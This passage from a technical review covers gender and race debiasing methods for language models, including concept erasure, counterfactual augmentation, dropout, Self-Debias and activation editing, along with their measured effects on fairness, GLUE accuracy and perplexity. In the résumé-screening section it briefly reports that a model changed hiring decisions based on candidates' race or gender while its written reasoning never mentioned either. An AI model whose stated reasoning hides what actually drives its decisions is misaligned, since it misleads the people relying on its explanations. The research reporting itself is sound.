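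R-LACE lowered occupation accuracy from 79.1% to 78.9% and narrowed the TPR gap from 0.145 to 0.109, while 100 rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 71.9% and narrowed the gap to 0.099. R-LACE therefore avoided most of INLP's accuracy loss in this experiment but left a slightly larger gap. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that, in word embeddings, one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

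*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search for a good projection with a formula. It proved that no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for men and women. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual (convex) loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, the classifier gives the same output for both averages, and a constant guess of that output does at least as well as the classifier.

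An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal, and many edits do that. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W "whitens" the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and different directions are uncorrelated. Q projects onto the direction that correlates with gender in the whitened data, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that carries linear information about gender, removing a single dimension when there are two genders. It requires no iterative training, and Belrose and colleagues found it about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

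On BERT vectors for Bias in Bios, LEACE lowered occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158. Refitting undid about two-thirds of the improvement, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors across the whole dataset. This matters for upstream mitigation because developers who receive debiased vectors normally train a new classifier on them.

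### Equal averages and unequal treatment

The gap in true positive rates (TPR) can return because LEACE gives men and women the same average vector across all occupations, while the TPR gap compares men and women within an occupation. Equal average vectors imply that any linear score has the same mean for both genders. This is a form of demographic parity, which is a different goal from equal true positive rates.

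*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that hiding gender across a whole dataset conflicts with hiding it among people of the same occupation whenever gender and occupation are correlated. Suppose 12% of the men and 2% of the women in a dataset are surgeons, and a linear "surgeon score" is on average 1 point higher for surgeons than for other people of the same gender. Surgeons then raise the men's average by 0.12 points and the women's by 0.02, so the overall averages are equal only if women score 0.10 points higher than men of the same status. Gender is then undetectable across the dataset but detectable among surgeons and among everyone else. The only way to avoid this is to use a score that doesn't distinguish surgeons from other people.

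He and colleagues tested this on face images and chest X-rays, not on text, but the proof applies to any vectors. They also proposed a version of LEACE that removes the attribute only within each class, much as INLP does when it trains on one occupation at a time. On the X-rays, this version recovered most of the performance that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE.

Another variant, SPLICE, explicitly protects task information. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), SPLICE tends to preserve accuracy on Bias in Bios better than earlier erasers when gender and occupation are highly correlated. The benefit depends on how the developer trains the classifier. He et al. point out that with a binary attribute, an ordinary linear classifier retrained to its optimum makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE, unless the training penalizes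 large weights.

### Non-linear classifiers and fine-tuning

All of these methods protect only against linear classifiers. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3% on GloVe vectors, a small neural network still identified a word's gender lean 85% of the time. After R-LACE, non-linear classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy. Both papers recommend feeding the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

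Stronger erasure methods exist, but they face the same problem when gender is correlated with other useful information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress a vector into a code that is statistically independent of gender, and another to reconstruct the original vector from the code and the gender label. If both succeed perfectly, the code contains everything in the vector except gender. On BERT vectors for Bias in Bios, their method hid gender from non-linear classifiers and lost less occupation accuracy than competing methods. The theory assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when it isn't, no method can completely erase gender and also preserve everything else.

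Fine-tuning BERT after erasure removes even the guarantee that a linear classifier cannot recover gender, because the projection was fitted to the vectors BERT produced before fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a model trained with the erasure in place might learn to encode the attribute in a non-linear form that the eraser does not remove.

A developer can avoid this by fine-tuning first and projecting afterwards. In the R-LACE experiments, this order hid gender but hardly affected fairness. After 100 rounds of INLP, the accuracy of gender prediction from fine-tuned BERT fell from 96.9% to about 53%, while the TPR gap moved only from 0.123 to 0.113, about one standard deviation across five runs. Occupation accuracy stayed at 85%. The TPR gap probably changed little because fine-tuned BERT combines gender with its other evidence about occupation before the last layer, where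 the projection acts. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the link between how predictable gender is and the size of the TPR gap "is not clear cut".

### Changing the fine-tuning data instead

Panda and colleagues left BERT's vectors alone and edited the biographies used for fine-tuning. Their method, D-BIAS, hides pronouns and also proxies, which are words that tend to appear alongside the pronouns of one gender. It finds these with pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

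PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

D-BIAS rescales this score to run from −1 to 1, then masks every word with a score above a chosen threshold. "Husband" is a typical proxy for a woman because it often appears in the phrase "her husband".

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, no debiasing | 86.0% | 0.145 |
| D-BIAS: pronouns and proxies masked | 84.4% | 0.088 |
| Only pronouns masked | 85.9% | 0.103 |
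| Random 30% of words masked | 85.4% | 0.110 |
| INLP | 85.0% | 0.113 |
| R-LACE, one dimension | 85.1% | 0.117 |

Every change to the data left a smaller gap than either projection method, and masking pronouns alone also gave higher accuracy. But Panda and colleagues do not appear to have rerun the projection methods. Their figures for INLP and R-LACE are identical to those for fine-tuned BERT in the R-LACE paper, where the unedited model had a gap of 0.123, compared with 0.145 in their own paper. Measured against each method's own baseline, D-BIAS narrowed the gap by 39% and INLP by 8%, so projection looks even worse after correcting for the different baselines.

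Random masking narrowed the gap almost as much as masking pronouns did, so some of the improvement may come from any training that prevents the model from relying on particular words. Masking the proxies as well seems to help, since D-BIAS narrowed the gap clearly more than either, but it also has the lowest accuracy in the table.

### Editing a language model that screens résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether editing internal vectors also makes the decisions of prompted language models fairer. They told each model to act as a recruiter and answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get an interview. They used real résumés for information technology jobs and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Because the résumés were otherwise identical, a difference in interview rates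 could not reflect a difference in qualifications, which is the usual objection to demographic parity.

The commercial models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substituted in one condition. The open models were Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The main results are averages across the four warnings.

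The warnings worked with simple prompts, and the open models' gaps were below 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt described Meta, the three commercial models' interview rates were 6 to 9 points higher for Black candidates than for white ones. Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women, though in one condition Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black candidates and for women.

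The gaps depended on the prompt in ways that would be hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in the Meta condition, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

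Later audits have found gaps in the same direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found that the bias had reversed between model generations. Only one model still favoured names associated with white people. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that higher scores for women are widespread among current models. A correction that assumed women or Black candidates were at a disadvantage would widen these gaps.

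The edit that Karvonen and Marks used, affine concept editing, does not depend on which group a model favours. They first ran each model on a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios and averaged its activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of each number and scaled to length 1, gives a direction u for race or gender. They then set every activation's component along u to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

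v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If u is (0.8, 0.6) and the two vectors from the earlier example stand for the group averages, their components along u are 2.2 and −1, so b is the average of these, 0.6. The edit moves the vectors to (0.72, 0.04) and (−0.72, 1.96), which both have a component of 0.6. INLP would instead set both components to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally processes. In early trials, setting the component to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

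Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every token, while the model read and answered the prompt. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so they tested it only on the open models. It reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most conditions and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the résumés had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The directions came from explicit signals in unrelated scenarios, so this result suggests that the models represent race similarly however they infer it.

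Karvonen and Marks tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B (from 73.2% to 69.5%). In conditions without bias, the average share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither measure shows whether the edited models still pick the best candidates, because the résumés have no correct answers attached. The prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description, so the models had little basis for judging suitability.

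The edit removes one direction per trait and does not guarantee that a non-linear classifier can't recover the trait, yet it nearly closed the gaps. The result probably differs from the biography experiments because nobody retrained anything after the edit. The later layers had learned to use gender and race in their original form, and without retraining they could not learn to use whatever traces remained. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the gaps return if a developer fine-tunes the model with the edit in place.

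## How debiased BERT and GPT-2 score on GLUE

Karvonen and Marks did not train their models further after editing them. In most older studies, researchers debiased a model and then fine-tuned it on a task. Meade and colleagues wrote the survey cited most often for the view that this leaves task accuracy intact. They debiased BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and fine-tuned each version on the nine GLUE tasks. The average scores mostly changed little. The results for individual tasks also suggest that accuracy stays intact under three of the four methods they could test, but the fourth, extra dropout, clearly hurt scores.

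### The methods

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) needs a list of word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" or "his" and "her". Meade and colleagues swapped the listed words in a tenth of English Wikipedia and continued pre-training for 2,000 steps on both the original and swapped sentences. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, had also tried training on the swapped sentences alone. That changed the models more but sometimes made them link occupations with the opposite gender from before.

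How well CDA works depends on its word list. After Webster and colleagues swapped gendered nouns and pronouns in the training data, BERT's completions of sentences about people described by nouns such as "the poetess" hardly depended on gender. Its completions of sentences about people identified by first name depended on gender almost as much as before, because the list contained no names.

Debiasing with extra dropout doesn't require a word list. BERT already applies 10% dropout to both its activations and its attention weights to keep it from memorising its training examples. The attention weights control how much each word's vector draws on the other words in the sentence. Webster and colleagues pre-trained BERT for another 100,000 steps with dropout raised to 20% for activations and 15% for attention weights. They reasoned that stereotypes are associations between words, so interrupting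 attention should weaken them. But dropout is indiscriminate, and *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) points out that it may also block desirable associations. Meade and colleagues used the same rates for BERT but only 2,000 steps.

SentenceDebias extends hard debiasing from words to sentences. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, collected sentences that contain a gendered word from sources such as Wikipedia, film reviews and Reddit, and made a copy of each with the word swapped. The model turns each pair of sentences into two vectors, fᵢ and mᵢ, with the mean μᵢ. Principal component analysis then finds the k perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₖ along which the differences fᵢ − μᵢ and mᵢ − μᵢ vary most. These directions span the gender subspace, and the method subtracts the part of every sentence vector h that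 lies in it:

h′ = h − Σⱼ (h · vⱼ)vⱼ

With k = 1, this is the neutralizing step of hard debiasing. Liang and colleagues left out the equalizing step because nobody can list all the sentences that would need it. They also applied the subtraction to every sentence, including rightly gendered ones such as "she gave birth to me". The paper's main formula subtracts the mean of all female or all male sentences instead of the mean of each pair. This is probably a slip, because it would cancel the average difference between the genders, and the paper's step-by-step algorithm appears to use the pair means.

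Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does the same kind of subtraction, using directions taken from gender classifiers. Meade and colleagues used 80 classifiers for BERT but only 10 for GPT-2, where using more made the method unstable.

Self-Debias works while the model is producing text. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, run the model twice on the same input x. The second time, they put a sentence in front of it that encourages biased text, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". For each possible next word w, they compare the two probabilities:

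Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x with the biased prompt)

A negative Δ(w) means that the prompt made the word w more likely, which suggests that the word is biased. The method multiplies the probability of each such word by e^(λΔ(w)), where the constant λ sets the strength of the debiasing. It leaves the other words unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model continues "She works as a" with "nurse" at probability 0.10 and "doctor" at 0.05, and the biased prompt changes these to 0.14 and 0.03. For "nurse", Δ is −0.04. With λ = 50, the method multiplies the probability of "nurse" by e⁻², or about 0.135, which leaves 0.0135. "Doctor" stays at 0.05 before rescaling, so it goes from half as likely as "nurse" to almost four times as likely.

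Schick and colleagues tested the method on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. An automatic classifier checked GPT-2's continuations for six kinds of offensive content. The average share it flagged fell from 39.4% to 28.8% with λ = 10, and to 17.6% with λ = 100. With λ = 100, human raters found the text slightly more fluent than before.

### Accuracy in the first tests of CDA and dropout

Webster and colleagues measured how strongly the behaviour of the large version of BERT depended on gender in three tasks. In coreference resolution, they correlated the model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation with the share of women in that occupation. On STS-B, GLUE's sentence-similarity task, they measured how much closer the model rated a sentence such as "A nurse is walking" to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", and correlated this difference with the occupation's share of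 women. On Bias in Bios, they measured how steeply the true positive rate gap (TPR gap) rises with an occupation's share of women. All three measures are zero for a model that shows no such pattern.

| Measure | Original BERT | Extra dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference: F1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Coreference: gender correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| STS-B: agreement with human ratings | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
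| STS-B: gender correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies: accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Biographies: gender slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

CDA lowered accuracy very little. Dropout clearly lowered accuracy on coreference, where scores barely varied over five training runs. Its effect on STS-B is less certain. The score was lower, but its standard deviation was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for the original model, so one or two failed runs could account for the drop. On ALBERT, both methods lowered accuracy by at most 0.01 on each task.

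Neither method made occupation classification fairer. Webster and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this because they found errors in the dataset's labels. They also suggest that the task differs from coreference and STS-B. A model with no concept of gender would score zero on those two measures, while a model may have to know that people describe men and women differently to recognise male and female surgeons equally well.

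### The GLUE scores

Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the gender-debiased models three times on each task and reported the mean scores on GLUE's validation data. The table adds averages that leave out WNLI, the smallest of the nine tasks.

| Method | BERT, all nine tasks | BERT, without WNLI | GPT-2, all nine tasks | GPT-2, without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.74 | 82.0 | 73.01 | 76.7 |
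| CDA | 77.52 | 82.5 | 74.21 | 78.2 |
| Extra dropout | 76.28 | 81.2 | 73.16 | 76.9 |
| INLP | 76.76 | 82.2 | 73.06 | 77.0 |
| SentenceDebias | 77.81 | 82.0 | 72.63 | 76.9 |

Across all nine tasks, three of the four debiased BERTs and one of the four debiased GPT-2s score lower than the original. Without WNLI, only BERT with extra dropout still scores lower.

WNLI deserves this suspicion because its validation set has only 71 questions, according to *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021). One question is therefore worth 1.4 points on the task and 0.16 points on the GLUE average. INLP lowered BERT's WNLI score from 43.66 to 32.86. That is fewer than eight more wrong answers per run, but it more than accounts for the whole drop in the GLUE average.

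A lower WNLI score may not mean the model is worse. Wang and colleagues, who created GLUE, note that some validation questions reuse a sentence from the training data with the opposite answer. A model that memorises its training examples gets these questions wrong, which explains how BERT can score below 50% on a task with two possible answers. Three of the five RoBERTa versions scored exactly 56.34, or 40 out of 71, probably because they gave the same answer to every question.

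WNLI had this reputation before the survey. In 2019, according to Nangia and Bowman, no system on the GLUE leaderboard had done better on the task than always guessing the most common answer, and BERT's developers had left it out of their own results. The *SuperGLUE* paper by Wang and colleagues reports that newer methods then reached 90.4% using extra training data.

### Whether the differences exceed noise

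Two fine-tuning runs on the same model and data give different scores because the random seed determines the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Meade and colleagues do not report the spread of their three runs, so it has to be estimated from other experiments. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds per task. The standard deviation was 0.07 points on QQP and 0.16 on QNLI, which have over 100,000 training examples each, and 0.93 on MRPC, which has 3,700. It was 18.2 on the SuperGLUE version of RTE. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) used 20 seeds and chose RTE, MRPC and CoLA because models trained on small datasets are less stable.

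Neither study covers WNLI. If WNLI scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, or three to four questions, the difference between two GLUE averages would have a standard error of about 0.45 points from WNLI alone. The changes for BERT with CDA (−0.22) and SentenceDebias (+0.07) are well within that. GPT-2's gain of 1.20 from CDA is larger, but most of it comes from CoLA, where the score rose from 29.10 to 37.57. Chance is at least as likely to explain that rise as extra training on Wikipedia making GPT-2 better at judging grammar, because the dropout version had just as much extra training and scored only 30.48.

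The losses from extra dropout recur across models. On QQP, where scores hardly vary between runs, it lowered the scores of all four models by 0.26 to 0.85 points. On CoLA, which tests grammar, BERT and RoBERTa each lost about 6 points, and ALBERT fell from 55.51 to 12.37. One failed run can't explain ALBERT's drop. A model that learns nothing scores about 0 on CoLA, so even if two of the three runs had failed completely, the third could have scored only about 37. ALBERT's GLUE average fell by 5.66 points, the largest change in the survey. ALBERT is normally trained without dropout, which may have made it more vulnerable, although Webster and colleagues had used the same 5% rate on the large ALBERT without such damage.

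Meade and colleagues also used a single pre-trained copy of each model, and pre-training is random too. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT 25 times, changing only the seed. On the coreference test, the gender correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across copies. They then trained every copy for 50,000 more steps with CDA. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy did not change significantly (62.6% to 62.3%, p = 0.21). This is stronger evidence than the GLUE averages that CDA reduces accuracy only slightly, though it covers only one task.

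Debiasing lowered GLUE scores for some newer models. In *A Trip Towards Fairness*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2023) debiased LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM by training small add-on matrices on sentences in which people had changed the references to gender, ethnicity or age. They report the median of five runs for eight GLUE tasks and found no meaningful drop for LLaMA and OPT. However, the smallest OPT model scored 50.23 on QNLI and 50.91 on SST-2 before debiasing, about the same as guessing, so its accuracy on those tasks had little room to fall. BLOOM got worse in 31 of 32 comparisons across four model sizes, which is too consistent to be noise. Its average stereotype score on StereoSet hardly changed, so debiasing lowered BLOOM's accuracy without making it less biased by that measure.

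### The cost in language modelling

GLUE scores show how well a model performs after fine-tuning. To find out what debiasing does to the model itself, Meade and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | the tokens before wᵢ))

N is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. BERT does not predict text from left to right, so its perplexity is measured by hiding one token at a time and is not comparable with GPT-2's.

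| Method | BERT: perplexity | BERT: stereotype score | GPT-2: perplexity | GPT-2: stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 60.3% | 30.2 | 62.7% |
| CDA | 4.1 | 59.6% | 35.3 | 64.0% |
| Extra dropout | 4.2 | 60.7% | 37.4 | 63.4% |
| INLP | 6.2 | 57.3% | 42.5 | 60.2% |
| SentenceDebias | 4.5 | 59.4% | 65.5 | 56.1% |
| Self-Debias | 5.5 | 59.3% | 31.9 | 60.8% |

The stereotype scores are for the gender examples in StereoSet, where 50% is ideal. SentenceDebias moved GPT-2 closest to that ideal but more than doubled its perplexity. The probability that GPT-2 typically assigns to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 65. This is serious damage to a model meant mainly for writing text, yet its GLUE average fell by only 0.38 points, all of it due to WNLI. INLP had similar but milder effects. BERT's lower perplexity after CDA and dropout may simply reflect the extra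 training on Wikipedia, as Meade and colleagues suggest.

### Why random guessing gets a perfect stereotype score

The damage to language modelling also makes the bias scores hard to interpret. A model that assigned probabilities at random would give StereoSet's stereotypical completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one half of the time. Its stereotype score would be 50% on average, which counts as unbiased, even though the model can't model language. CrowS-Pairs has the same weakness. As Meade and colleagues point out, a debiasing method can improve these scores just by making the model worse at modelling language.

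To guard against this, StereoSet includes a language modelling score, which measures how often a model ranks a meaningful completion above a senseless one such as "our housekeeper is computer". A random model would score about 50 out of 100, and GPT-2 scores 91.0. But the test is easy, and GPT-2 still scored 87.4 after SentenceDebias had doubled its perplexity. StereoSet also calculates a combined score by multiplying the language modelling score by min(s, 100 − s)/50, where s is the stereotype score. The combined score is 50 for a random model, about 68 for the original GPT-2 and about 77 for the version with SentenceDebias, so the damaged model scores clearly higher than the original.

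Some improvements don't appear to come from damage to the model. SentenceDebias lowered BERT's stereotype score by 0.9 points without changing its perplexity, and Self-Debias lowered GPT-2's by 1.8 points with little harm. CDA raised both GPT-2's perplexity and its stereotype score, so damage doesn't always improve the score. But the largest improvement in the table came with the greatest damage, and we can't tell from the stereotype score alone how much of that improvement is a real reduction in bias.

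### What fine-tuning restores

Meade and colleagues conjecture that GLUE scores hold up after debiasing because fine-tuning lets a model relearn anything the task needs that debiasing removed. They did not test this, but other results are consistent with it. Liang and colleagues applied SentenceDebias to BERT after fine-tuning, then trained only a linear classifier on the debiased representations, so BERT itself could not adapt. Its score fell from 92.7 to 89.1 on SST-2, from 57.6 to 55.4 on CoLA and from 91.3 to 90.6 on QNLI. When Meade and colleagues debiased first and fine-tuned afterwards, the scores on the same tasks changed by −0.3, +0.5 and +0.1.

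Webster and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing some of BERT's 24 layers during fine-tuning on STS-B. When most layers could change, the dropout version was about as accurate as the original, though its scores were unstable. It was less accurate than the original when most layers were frozen, which suggests that dropout had removed useful information that fine-tuning could otherwise restore. The CDA version was as accurate as the original regardless of how many layers were frozen.

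If the conjecture is right, fine-tuning could relearn the bias too. Fine-tuning trains the model to use whatever reduces errors on the labelled examples, including information about gender when it helps to predict the label. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on LEACE vectors, it regained accuracy, but most of its TPR gap also returned. Liang and colleagues themselves warn that a debiased model can reproduce and amplify biases in the data used for fine-tuning.

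How much of the bias returns seems to depend on the task. On STS-B, the gender correlation rose during fine-tuning in the original BERT and the dropout version, but both debiased versions stayed below the original. Webster and colleagues concluded that debiasing makes a model resist relearning bias, so developers could debias it once and benefit in many applications. Their results for biographies do not support this, because both debiased versions ended up with about the same gender slope as the original. Relearning would explain that, since the occupation labels in the biographies correlate strongly with gender. Alternatively, CDA and dropout may never have removed the information that the classifier uses.

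The survey can't settle the question because it doesn't measure downstream fairness. Meade and colleagues state that they did not investigate harm in applications or whether debiasing reduces it. They also ran GLUE only on models debiased for gender, so how debiasing for race or religion affects GLUE scores remains unknown. Self-Debias, the method they judged best, has no GLUE score because it leaves the model's weights and vectors unchanged. It was the only method that improved the bias scores of both BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

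## Losses that an average GLUE score can hide

Meade and colleagues' GLUE averages mostly changed little after debiasing, but an average can hide a loss that falls on a small share of the test items. Debiasing for gender mainly changes how a model handles words such as "she" and "nurse". Suppose a tenth of the items contain such words, and accuracy falls by 5 points on those items and stays the same on the rest. The overall score then falls by only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, which is hard to tell apart from the difference between two training runs. In general, if a share s of the items changes by a points and the rest change by b points, then

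overall change = s × a + (1 − s) × b

### Scoring the affected items separately

In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki argue that GLUE hides losses in this way. They counted how many items in GLUE's validation data contain a female word, a male word or an occupation.

| Task | All items | With a female word | With a male word | With an occupation |
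|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 174 | 722 | 96 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 187 | 691 | 75 |
| MRPC | 408 | 101 | 391 | 96 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 7,415 | 29,638 | 3,331 |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 513 | 1,277 | 151 |
| MNLI | 9,832 | 3,467 | 8,875 | 1,415 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 2,149 | 5,371 | 1,066 |
| RTE | 277 | 113 | 269 | 94 |
| WNLI | 71 | 27 | 71 | 6 |

Occupations appear in about 9% of the items in CoLA and SST-2 and in 34% of those in RTE. Kaneko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each task with and without debiasing, then scored each group of items separately. They tested counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), extra dropout and context debiasing.

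Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, introduced context debiasing, which retrains the whole model to minimise

L = 0.2 Σ (vₐ · hₜ)² + 0.8 Σ ‖uᵢ − uᵢ′‖²

In the first sum, hₜ is the vector of an occupation word in a particular sentence, and vₐ is the average vector of a gendered word such as "she". The sum is zero when every occupation vector is perpendicular to every gendered one. The second sum covers all the words in sentences that contain a gendered word. It penalises any difference between a word's new vector uᵢ and its original vector uᵢ′, so that the model retains the gender information in those sentences.

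Averaged over the nine tasks, the scores changed as follows:

| Method | All items | Female words | Male words | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.23 | −1.09 |
| Extra dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Context debiasing | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

Debiasing lowered scores more on items with female words than on the full set in all 27 combinations of task and method. The extra loss was under half a point in 22 of them. The largest was for CDA on CoLA, where the score fell by 3.42 points on items with female words and by 1.36 overall.

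CDA may particularly hurt performance on CoLA because the task is to judge grammar. Kaneko and colleagues applied it during fine-tuning, and swapping words without regard to context could turn "Mary hurt herself" into "Mary hurt himself". If the new sentence keeps its "grammatical" label, the model learns a mistake. The model can also lose accurate information about gender, as in their own example, where "She gets pregnant" becomes "He gets pregnant".

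### Problems with the counts and scores

The counts for male words are too high to be right. They include every item in WNLI, 98% of those in QNLI and 69% of the short sentences in CoLA. Kaneko and colleagues do not explain how they matched words to items. The most likely explanation is that their program searched for strings of letters instead of whole words, so "the" counted as male because it contains "he", and "other" counted as female because it contains "her". Both groups would then include many sentences that have nothing to do with gender, making any real difference between them and the full set harder to detect.

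Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the counts. With context debiasing, the QNLI score rose by 0.25 points overall but fell by 0.06 on the 5,371 items with male words. By the formula above, the other 92 items must have improved by about 18 points. BERT normally gets about 91% of QNLI right, so a gain that large would be possible only if those 92 items were unusually difficult.

WNLI has only six items with an occupation, so each one changes the score on that subset by 16.7 points, and a single run could not produce the reported change of −2.71 for CDA. An average over many runs could, but the paper gives neither the number of runs nor their spread. The results consistently point in the same direction, which supports the argument that GLUE averages understate the damage, but the sizes of the changes are not reliable.

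### Debiasing by degrees

Kaneko and colleagues also varied the strength of debiasing by applying CDA to a fraction r of the examples. They raised r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and fine-tuned a model at each step. If a test set is sensitive to debiasing, the performance loss should grow with r.

As a check that r controlled the amount of bias, the models classified pairs of sentences such as "The driver owns a cabinet" and "The man owns a cabinet". Neither sentence entails or contradicts the other, so the correct label is "neutral". Models trained with a higher r predicted "neutral" more often.

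On the three largest tasks, QQP, MNLI and QNLI, the losses on items with female words, male words and occupations grew with r. The loss over all items rose and fell irregularly on QQP and MNLI. On QNLI it closely followed the loss for male words, because the two sets share 98% of their items. This experiment is better evidence than the single comparisons, because chance is less likely to produce a steady trend over eleven settings, but it covers only one model and one method.

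### Forgetting after a second round of pre-training

An average over tasks can also hide a loss that falls mostly on one or two of them. Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) found such a loss in RoBERTa in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*. Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. The researchers suspected that debiasing causes it, because debiasing often means further training on a small, specialised set of texts.

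They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention a stereotyped profession, such as "nurse", and added a copy of each with the gendered words swapped. This produced 6.1 gigabytes of text, compared with the 160 gigabytes of varied text used to train RoBERTa originally. They trained all RoBERTa's weights on the new text for another 100,000 steps, then fine-tuned the model on eight GLUE tasks, leaving out WNLI. As a control, they repeated the extra training on the same Wikipedia sentences without swapping any words.

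| Task | Original RoBERTa | Extra training, words swapped | Extra training, no swapping | GEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 64.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 50.5 |
| RTE | 78.4 | 60.2 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| MRPC | 91.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| STS-B | 90.7 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| SST-2 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| MNLI | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| QQP | 91.8 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| QNLI | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
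| Average | 86.5 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 83.3 |

The average GLUE score fell by 6.3 points, and CoLA and RTE account for 87% of that drop. The other six tasks lost 1.1 points on average. CoLA and RTE have little training data, so fine-tuning can do less to repair the model. Scores barely changed on tasks with hundreds of thousands of training examples.

About four-fifths of the loss came from training on a narrow set of texts, since the control lost 5.1 points without gender swapping. Swapping accounts for the remaining 1.2 points. Fatemi and colleagues found that it sometimes creates errors when a rare gendered noun such as "spinster" is missing from the word list, so the pronoun changes but the noun doesn't.

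The proposed remedy, gender equality prompts (GEEP), freezes all of RoBERTa's existing weights. It gives each of 303 professions a new input vector that starts with random values, and trains only those vectors on the swapped text. When "nurse" appears in the input, the model uses the new vector instead of the old one. The new vectors contain about 233,000 numbers, or 0.21% of the model's size.

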